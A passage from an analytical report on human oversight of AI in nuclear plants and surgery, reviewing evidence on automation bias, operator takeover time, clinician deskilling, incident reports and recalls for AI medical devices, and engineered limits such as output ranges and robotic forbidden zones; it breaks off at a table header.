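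The 7% isn't comparable with the 60.6% for surgeons because the two measure different things. Aubreville's experiment shows that making an independent judgement first doesn't fully protect people, but it doesn't show how much this helps, because no group saw the advice first. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. A surgeon could easily name the cystic duct aloud before turning on an overlay, but a reactor crew with two minutes to respond to a fault may not have time to make its own diagnosis first.

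**Showing uncertainty.** Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but the mammogram experiment didn't test this. One case in the Nottingham study hints that it might help. The AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged this mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured readers, but a low score on a real cancer could reassure them too.

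A more drastic version hides the outputs that are most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this could reduce automation bias by 41.7%. In their knee study, that would lower the error rate with AI from 3.6% to about 2.9%, if nothing else changed. The estimate does not come from a trial, and hiding an output creates a new risk, because someone who sees no mark may conclude that the AI checked the area and found nothing. The screen would need to state clearly that an output has been hidden.

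**Planting errors.** Bye suggests mixing bad advice with good to keep operators from becoming complacent. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, and a crew receives ten per shift. The crew would encounter a real error about once every 100 shifts, and it is hard to stay suspicious for that long. If one in every 100 recommendations were a deliberate error, the crew would face a test about every ten shifts.

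No published study seems to have tested this remedy in either field. The existing experiments give some reason to doubt it, because their participants in effect faced many planted errors. About three in ten suggestions were wrong in the mammogram study, and apparently in the incision study too, but participants still followed most of the wrong ones. Frequent errors alone don't seem to make people good at spotting them. A planted error would probably need immediate feedback, so that the operator learns what they missed and why. It would also have to be harmless if nobody noticed it, so a training simulator is a much better place for it than a running plant or an operation.

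In a randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez, errors in an AI model's suggestions misled physicians even though they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All 44 physicians were free to ignore the model. Some received its normal suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious deliberate errors in three of six written cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

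Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which members of the public answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly, while those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly and were much less willing to admit they didn't know. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more cautious but didn't remove the effect. Surgeons and operators already have far more at stake than a small payment, so reminding them of their responsibility seems unlikely to achieve much on its own.

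**Using different evidence.** By the arithmetic above, a check is more useful when it relies on information the AI doesn't have. An X-ray of the bile ducts can show anatomy that neither the surgeon nor the software can see in the camera image. But the surgeon still has to read the X-ray correctly, and surgeons in the bile duct study by Way and colleagues misread most of the routine X-rays that showed an injury.

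A control room could apply the same principle with its existing staff by withholding the AI's diagnosis from the shift technical advisor until the advisor has reached their own from the instruments. This would address deference to the AI, but not a sensor fault that misleads everyone. It would also take time and keep a trained person on shift, which would conflict with any plan to use AI to reduce the crew.

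## Can someone who mostly watches still take over?

A person who catches the machine's mistake may then have to take over its work. To do so, they need to know what is happening, have time to act, and still be able to do the work themselves. An operator who has lost track of the plant needs longer to diagnose the problem, and one who is out of practice needs longer to act.

### Awareness

Someone who watches a controller regulate the water level in a tank may know the current level but not what caused it or how it will change. If the controller fails, they have to work this out while the level keeps changing. Bainbridge described this out-of-the-loop problem.

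Psychologists use the term *lumberjack effect* for the idea that more automation should improve performance while it works and make things worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The claim rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of a task or took on a later stage of the work. The stages run from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

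The experiments measured performance in too many ways to average the results directly, so the researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. A score of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average score |
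|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Mental workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the score was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This is probably because people have to keep track of the situation to choose the action themselves. If so, software that only diagnoses a failing pump should leave a crew better prepared to take over than software that also selects the procedure.

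The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. The scores also measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people became. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, which seriously limits how well the results can predict what a licensed reactor crew would do.

### Licensed crews in a simulator

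Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from procedure software. Contrary to the prediction, their awareness rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures, and concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about relying on the lumberjack effect.

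Other experiments had similar results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, compared six experiments in realistic settings, mostly with professionals such as pilots, air traffic controllers and reactor operators. None of the five that measured awareness found a loss, and none of the three that measured performance after a failure found a decline. They also describe a 2009 study at the Halden laboratory in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, with operators helping when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, logs and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, and identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

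Crews might differ from students partly because they work with more complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot simply be extended to the other. Crews also have training, procedures and colleagues, any of which might keep them informed while the automation does the work.

Wickens and colleagues think the 2020 experiment was the wrong test of the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when software stops working or suggests a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the simulated plant failed while the procedure software kept working. It would not be surprising if working software helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

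They have other objections too. The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation. The study also had only eight crews. When each crew is compared with itself, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is somewhat larger than one standard deviation, which is a big effect.

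The objection about the valve seems the most important here, because the question is whether a crew can take over from an AI that has failed. The simulator results are a good reason not to assume that automation makes licensed crews lose track of the plant, but they provide little evidence about whether those crews could rescue the plant from faulty automation. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes newer Halden work on this question, with failures such as two automatic systems working against each other. That work tests operators one at a time, so it leaves out whatever protection a crew provides.

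### Time

A takeover works only if the person finishes before the harm occurs:

*time to spare = time until harm − (detection + diagnosis + action)*

Some reactors have automatic systems that shut them down and cool them after a fault, so operators don't need to act for tens of minutes. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot might have seconds before it cuts a blood vessel. Suppose the reactor's designers allow 30 minutes, and the robot's instrument is 15 millimetres from an artery and drifting towards it at 10 millimetres per second. The times below are invented for illustration and count from the moment of failure.

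| | Reactor | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 0: an AI controller wrongly cuts the water supply to a steam generator | 0: the instrument leaves its planned path |
| **Detection** | 1 minute: the crew has acknowledged the alarm | 0.8 seconds: the surgeon sees that the instrument is off course |
| **Diagnosis** | 12 minutes: the crew agrees on the cause and the procedure | 1.5 seconds: the surgeon realises that it is heading for the artery |
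| **Action** | 15 minutes: the crew has restored the supply with a backup pump | 1.9 seconds: the surgeon has pressed stop and the arm has halted |
| **Harm if nobody acts** | 30 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| **Time to spare** | 15 minutes | −0.4 seconds |

By the time the robot stops, the instrument is 4 millimetres past the near wall of the artery, even though the surgeon is alert, competent and has a working stop button. Both workplaces could require a qualified person to supervise the AI and be able to override it, but this rule would not protect the surgeon's patient. It is workable for the reactor because the crew could take twice as long over the diagnosis, perhaps because they had been out of the loop, and still finish in time, at 26 minutes.

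More vigilance is unlikely to help the surgeon much, but changing the robot might. At half the speed, the instrument would take 3 seconds to reach the artery, leaving the surgeon 1.1 seconds to spare (or somewhat less, since a slower drift is harder to notice). Krieger's gallbladder robot announces each action before taking it, and if it paused for five seconds in between, the surgeon could object to a clip on the wrong structure before the arm moved. The pause wouldn't help if the robot announced the right action and then missed.

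In the Arkansas incident that Mascherona and colleagues cite, reactor power rose too far within about 40 seconds, less time than the crew in the table needs to acknowledge the alarm. A surgical robot milling a hip according to a misaligned plan might take minutes to do serious damage, and a surgeon who notices early can stop it with most of the bone intact. This contrast applies to these two failures, not to nuclear power and surgery as a whole.

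The time limit also runs from the start of the failure, even if the alarm sounds later. Suppose a controller compensates for a leak and so delays the alarm by 20 minutes. The same crew, working just as fast, would finish 35 minutes after the leak began, five minutes too late.

Even the 30 minutes depend on someone maintaining the equipment that provides them. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) predicts that operators of these reactors will do less active control and more monitoring and maintenance to keep the automatic functions and passive safety features ready. It concludes that risk analysts will need to pay more attention to latent errors. If a maintenance team has left a valve in the cooling system closed, the crew might think they have 30 minutes when they have only 10.

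Timing crews and surgeons through realistic failures could supply the number of seconds or minutes that the regulators' four-region chart leaves open.

### Skill and the Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

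| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre UK that this extra workload might explain the fall (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest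 drops, perhaps partly because those initial rates were high by chance. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed may have been mostly less dangerous.

The last row of the table shows that these doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. The patients or the workload might have changed, which would lower the rate with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, those trials compared AI with weakened doctors. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

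"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and it would be odd for them to forget what a polyp looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors should recover faster than they would from a loss of skill.

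### A Norwegian trial without the loss

A later trial fits this interpretation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

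| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced (the 36.3% partly reflects older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease). This doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

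Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing matters most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI might therefore have a harmful effect that fades after doctors stop using it. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. Over three years, though, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

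The Polish situation is more relevant to human oversight. An operator has to take over from an AI while it is still in use, not months after the plant has removed it, so a temporary loss would still matter. But Sánchez is right to treat the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming.

There is less evidence from surgery itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes loss of manual skill due to AI in heart surgery as plausible but not yet established. In *The digital scalpel*, a commentator asks whether surgeons will lose the ability to identify anatomy if AI does it for them, but offers no data on surgeons.

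Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and their experience suggests which skills are at risk. Casner (2014) reports that pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. If the same is true of reactors and surgery, an operator will still know how to start a pump but may be slower to work out which pump has failed, and a surgeon may still dissect neatly but be less sure which duct is which.

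### Keeping people in practice

Real takeovers are too rare to keep anyone in practice. Suppose operators have to take over from an AI running a plant twice a year, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew would then face a takeover about once every two and a half years. Four simulated takeovers a year would give each crew ten in the same period.

Some evidence suggests that simulator practice carries over to real work. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* cites randomised studies, from before the current AI era, in which virtual-reality training improved surgeons' performance in the operating room. Practising to a set standard on a simulator also improved their keyhole suturing. These studies looked at people learning a skill, so they don't show how many hours of practice would preserve it in someone who has mostly stopped using it. A simulator also can't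 fully reproduce the pressure of being responsible for a patient. The review recommends rehearsing technology failures, including corrupted data, wrong prompts, a broken device and an emergency switch to open surgery. It also recommends testing surgeons without AI to see what they can still do.

The other remedy, which Bainbridge suggested, is regular work without the machine. The US licensing rule described earlier requires reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, but an operator who spent those shifts watching an AI would presumably keep an active licence. If Casner's results apply, a better rule would require a certain number of unaided diagnoses.

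The Polish study gives a reason for caution about this remedy too. After AI was introduced, doctors in the study still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. That is far more manual practice than any plant or hospital is likely to schedule. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Manual practice in surgery also puts patients at greater risk if the AI works well. Suppose software halves the rate of major bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%, and surgeons switch it off for one operation in ten. The average rate becomes 0.165%, or 1.5 extra injuries per 10,000 operations. To be worthwhile, the practice would have to prevent more injuries than that when the software fails. Surgeons could avoid most of these extra injuries by identifying the anatomy themselves, then turning the software on before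 they cut anything.

*A-CPES* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in energy systems, would test staff with an "unplug-the-agent" drill. The company withdraws the AI and measures whether the people on duty can take over within the time the process allows. The drill tests awareness, speed and skill together, and it can reveal a decline in them that doesn't appear in any measure of the AI's performance. The proposal makes the drill a condition for letting an AI keep either of the two highest levels of autonomy. A nuclear plant could run the drill on its simulator, ideally without warning, since a crew that expects to lose the AI will probably watch more closely.

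## New failures that AI brings, and engineered limits on them

Practicing with the AI unplugged prepares people for an obvious outage, but it is harder to prepare for an AI that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Engineers can restrict what the AI can do and have a simpler safeguard protect the plant or the patient, so that protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error in time. This works considerably better for reactors than for surgery, where the most prominent allegations of harm have arisen.

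### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system for operations inside the nose and sinuses, which are close to the base of the skull and the carotid arteries that supply the brain. It combines the patient's scans with instrument tracking to show the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

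A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports the FDA received about TruDi before and after AI was added. In roughly three years without AI, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

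Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI with any of the injuries.

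According to Acclarent, the AI recognises parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead concern the displayed position of the instrument, which a navigation system has to provide with or without AI. The new software might have interfered with that display, but *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, points out that a wrong position could also come from the tracking equipment or from the way staff set up and used the system. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, performed the operations behind both lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence.

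The courts have not yet ruled on the cause. In February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in one suit to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves (Mealey's, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that on 21 September a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent about redacted parts of its documents. Those documents could matter more than the incident reports if they show how the company tested the software.

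### What the reports can't show

Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years). If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed, but nobody has published the number of operations. Staff may also have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But many incidents go unreported, so the true number of injuries could be higher than 10.

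The FDA warns against this kind of before-and-after comparison. *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency's description of its database of device reports, states that the reports alone cannot be used to establish how often something happens, "evaluate a change in event rates over time" or compare devices. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, especially if nobody has examined the device. The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate by comparing the displayed and actual positions of instruments with the old and new software.

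Reports about AI devices are often too incomplete to help with this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports recorded a death, but the text of both indicated that the device was unrelated to it. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the reports. The two largest sources were a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so we can learn almost nothing about surgery from the total.

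### Recalls

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than incident reports, because a recall means somebody has decided that a product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route.

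The 43% is a share of recalls, not the share of AI devices that fail in their first year. Manufacturers recalled only about 3.4% of the devices within a year and 8% within five years. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern with slightly lower numbers. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The recall rate was 12% for products that combine software with equipment, such as surgical robots and navigation systems, and 2% for software-only products. Equipment can break for reasons unrelated to AI, so this difference doesn't show that the AI in the combined products is worse.

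Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Software faults and wrong outputs were nearly as common. An engineer who wants to limit the harm from an AI device therefore has to consider its users as well as the algorithm.

The nuclear industry has no comparable record. In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety applications as limited, so the nuclear failures below are ones that engineers anticipate but that have not hurt anybody.

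### Wrong answers from software that still works

A pump usually fails because a part has worn out or broken, but an AI component can start giving wrong answers when only its surroundings have changed since engineers tested it. Suppose a plant trains software to recognise a failing pump by its vibration, then installs a new model of pump that vibrates more. The software may report a fault that isn't there. If staff then make it less sensitive, it may miss a real one.

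CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish two kinds of drift. In *data drift*, the training data no longer represent what the AI encounters in operation. In *model drift*, the model no longer represents the process itself. They also warn against using an AI for a new task without checking its training data. For example, a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building might do worse in a room full of safety equipment. Similarly, surgical software trained on uninflamed gallbladders can have difficulty with an inflamed one.

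Incident reporting may not catch such failures. Babic and colleagues argue that drift and poor performance in a new group of patients don't fit the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction, which grew out of experience with hardware such as stents and hip implants. A hospital's software could become steadily less accurate without any single event that anyone would think to report.

A second danger is that an AI's wrong answer can look like a correct one. A surgical navigation screen shows the surgeon's instrument at one exact point even when that point is 5 millimetres off, and a language model can describe a nonexistent valve as fluently as a real one. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and check a gauge against other instruments, but an AI's internal workings don't give them a similar way to catch errors.

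The repeatability that Bye sees in conventional machine-learning algorithms, mentioned earlier, doesn't prevent errors, but it helps with testing because a test that finds an error once will find it every time. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a test can miss an error. If a model gave a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 1,000 attempts, it would pass ten test runs on that question 99% of the time.

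### One fault in many places

Sharing one AI across reactor sites creates the risk of common-cause failure mentioned earlier. Suppose engineers at each of 50 plants decide how often to service an emergency pump, and each plant has an independent 1% chance of choosing a dangerously long interval. An average of 0.5 plants would have the error, and the chance that ten or more would have it at once is less than one in a billion.

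Now suppose that all 50 plants follow the same AI tool, which also has a 1% chance of getting the interval wrong. The average number of plants with the error is still 0.5, but there is now a 99% chance that no plant has it and a 1% chance that all 50 do. An owner who looks only at the average would miss the risk that a regulator has to shut down the whole fleet.

The shared tool also makes the mistake harder to notice. When plants decide separately, an engineer may wonder why a neighbouring plant services the same pump twice as often. When 50 plants use one tool, they all get the same answer, which looks like independent agreement. However, once somebody finds the error, one correction can fix it at every plant.

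Medical devices already share faults on a large scale, whereas a surgeon's habitual mistake endangers only that surgeon's own patients. In the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered 935,063 units, an average of about 8,600 per recall.

### How cutting turbine maintenance can wear down safety

In the regulators' turbine example, described earlier, an AI recommends less maintenance and the reactor protection system ends up having to act more often. A simple formula shows why this matters:

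*failed shutdowns per year = demands for a shutdown per year × chance that protection fails on each demand*

Suppose the turbine causes a shutdown once every two years, and the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. A failed shutdown would then occur about once in 200,000 years. If the reduced maintenance leads to two shutdowns a year, the figure becomes once in 50,000 years. The risk has quadrupled, although the protection system is as reliable as before and the AI never touched it. (The numbers are invented, and a failed shutdown doesn't always damage the core.)

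Each of the AI's recommendations might look sensible to the turbine's manager, since dropping the tasks saves money and the turbine mostly runs well. The AI would probably also pass a test on turbine data. The damage appears only when someone counts the demands that turbine trips place on another system.

Bye is right that human oversight should be easier in maintenance than in the control room, because there is more time to analyse the implications. But that time helps only if the reviewer looks beyond the turbine. He also reports that many risk analysts are discussing whether hidden errors from maintenance and design will make up a larger share of the risk in future plants.

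### Safe use of an AI that isn't safe

In Bye's earlier comparison, 94% of answers were correct, but nuclear process control needs a failure rate of about one in a million. Better models narrow this gap, but it is hard to prove that they have closed it. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million consecutive successes under realistic conditions, according to the zero-failure calculation used for surgical robots. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider it impossible to get significant assurance of an AI system's safety from testing alone.

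The alternative is to design the plant so that it stays safe even when the AI is wrong. Bye credits R. Winther with asking whether people can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. The main tool is confinement, or restricting the AI's inputs, outputs and authority so that its failure cannot cause unacceptable harm. The safety claim the owner makes to the regulator then rests on traditional equipment that engineers know how to test.

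Bye assesses AI failures using the three questions that nuclear engineers ask about any risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For a learned controller that keeps a tank at the right level, he thinks engineers can answer the first two by confining and testing the controller, and deal with the third through a backup safety system. The answers change further out in the plant's nested loops.

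| Part of the plant | Possible use of AI | What could limit a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop, where controllers run routine processes | Holding the level of a tank | Restricted inputs and outputs, with the safety loop as backup |
| Safety loop, which shuts the plant down in an emergency | Bye considers the field not ready | Different kinds of equipment, analogue backups and mathematical proof of the software's logic |
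| Operators in the control room | Filtering alarms or suggesting a diagnosis | The crew's own analysis, with the safety loop as backup |
| Offline work | Planning maintenance, designing equipment or searching reports of past events | Time for engineers to verify the result |

Judging AI by how it is used is more useful than asking whether it is safe enough for nuclear power in general, but a tool's use can change without anybody changing the software. Bye gives the example of an AI that searches reports of past events. It raises few concerns while engineers use it to plan improvements. If a crew consults it during a fault, it becomes part of the control loop and needs the same scrutiny as any other operator aid.

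### Limits on outputs

In the inner loop, engineers can confine an AI's output to a fixed range. Suppose an AI controls a valve that feeds a tank, and a conventional device prevents the valve from opening beyond 60% or closing below 40%. The valve stays within that range whatever the AI commands. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC observe that if every output in the allowed range is safe, engineers can trust the surrounding system instead of the AI.

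Limiting each command separately may not be enough. A valve held 60% open may be harmless for a minute but overfill the tank in an hour. The designer then also has to limit how long the valve stays open that far, or add a separate switch that closes it when the water gets too high. Each limit is simple, but someone has to anticipate sequences of individually acceptable commands that would cause trouble.

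Tight limits also reduce the benefit of using AI. If the best setting is sometimes 70% but the limits exclude it, the AI cannot use it. The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job and accept that this may not be AI. If the limits must be so narrow that the AI barely improves on a conventional controller, a plant may as well keep the conventional one.

### Shutdown and passive cooling

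Independent protection lowers the standard that an AI controller has to meet, but does not remove it. The classic example is the reactor protection system. Suppose an AI controller pushes the reactor past a safety limit once a year, and the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. Using the formula above, an unprotected failure would occur about once in 100,000 years. The combination might be near the required reliability even though the AI alone is nowhere near it. If the AI pushed the reactor past the limit every day, however, an unprotected failure would occur about once in 270 years.

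The calculation also assumes that the AI cannot affect the protection system, which separate wiring doesn't guarantee. Bye mentions that the Halden project has used an early form of machine learning since the 1990s to validate signals and calibrate instruments. If a plant relied on such a tool to decide which sensors needed attention, and the tool overlooked a drifting sensor that feeds the protection system, the shutdown could come too late, even if the tool had no connection to the reactor's controls.

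Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay, roughly 6% of full power at first and less than 1% after a day. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi had all shut down before they lost cooling. A safety claim that covers only the shutdown is therefore incomplete.

Many new reactor designs use passive cooling. Water heated by the core becomes lighter and rises to a heat exchanger or a pool, where it cools, becomes heavier and sinks back to the core. Gravity drives this flow without any command, and an AI cannot change that. But some designs need a valve to open before the flow can start, and all of them need clear pipes and enough water. An AI that plans the inspection of those valves could still cause the cooling to fail, so it deserves more scrutiny than its maintenance role suggests.

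Nuclear plants do have a strong safeguard against faults in the control loop, though, because engineers know what condition the reactor should end up in and can build equipment that gets it there without input from the AI.

### Forbidden zones

The closest surgical equivalent is a forbidden zone, a region that the robot will not enter even if the surgeon or the AI commands it to. Engineers call such boundaries *virtual fixtures*. Russell Taylor proposed protective boundaries of this kind in his commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*.

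Software creates a zone around an artery by outlining the artery on a scan and adding a margin. The surgical team aligns the scan with the patient on the table, so that each point on the scan corresponds to a point in the body. During the operation, the robot tracks the tip of its instrument and calculates the tip's distance from the zone's boundary. It checks each commanded movement against that distance and slows or blocks the movement if necessary.

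Saxena and Saxena (2025), in *Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics*, combine several such protections in a design that nobody has yet built or tested. An AI would carry out specific tasks only while the surgeon held down a pedal and the system's confidence was high enough. A separate filter would block unsafe movements by using, among other methods, a *control barrier function*. In its simplest form this is a speed limit that tightens near the boundary:

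*greatest speed towards the boundary = k × distance to the boundary*

In the earlier timing example, the drifting robot's instrument was 15 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 10 millimetres per second. The surgeon's stop took effect after 1.9 seconds, when the instrument had already gone 4 millimetres too far. With a boundary 3 millimetres outside the artery and *k* set to 1 per second, the instrument starts 12 millimetres from the boundary and can at first continue at full speed. Its speed limit falls to 5 millimetres per second when it is 5 millimetres from the boundary, and to 1 millimetre per second when it is 1 millimetre away. When the surgeon's stop takes effect, the instrument is still almost 5 millimetres from the artery.

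The zone thus solves a problem that closer attention from the surgeon could not solve, and it also protects the patient from some of the surgeon's own slips. The confidence requirement seems less dependable, because an AI can be confident and wrong. The pedal has the same weakness as any stop button, because it works only if the surgeon realises it is time to let go.

### An operation has no shutdown button

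A surgical robot that stops halfway leaves a person to finish the operation. The danger depends on when it stops. Stopping before the first clip goes onto an artery is harmless, but stopping halfway through cutting the artery, with one clip badly placed, could let the patient bleed.

The safest response therefore changes from step to step. An arm being used only to look around should probably withdraw, while one holding a bleeding vessel closed should keep holding it. Releasing tissue may be right at one step but tear something at another. An engineer could write a different fallback for each step, but the robot's software would then have to identify the current step. In the rabbit appendix experiment, the software meant to do this usually gave a different answer from the surgeon.

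The safety stop in the same experiment ended well because a surgeon could finish the procedure by hand. For most procedures, a forbidden zone can prevent one particular injury, but a person still has to complete the operation safely. Surgeons therefore need the manual skill to take over, even though the engineered limit makes their reaction time less important.

Regulators are still working out how to assess surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the FDA is also planning a two-day public workshop on evaluating systems with autonomous or remote capabilities.

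### The map can be wrong

A forbidden zone protects the place where the system's map puts the artery. If the map puts the artery 5 millimetres farther away than it really is, a boundary 3 millimetres outside the mapped artery lies 2 millimetres inside the real one. The robot could then cut into the artery without crossing the boundary.

The map's total error comes from several sources. The table gives invented but plausible standard deviations of these errors for bone, which keeps its shape, and for soft tissue, which moves when the surgeon pulls on it or the patient breathes. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations.

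| Source of error | Bone | Soft tissue |
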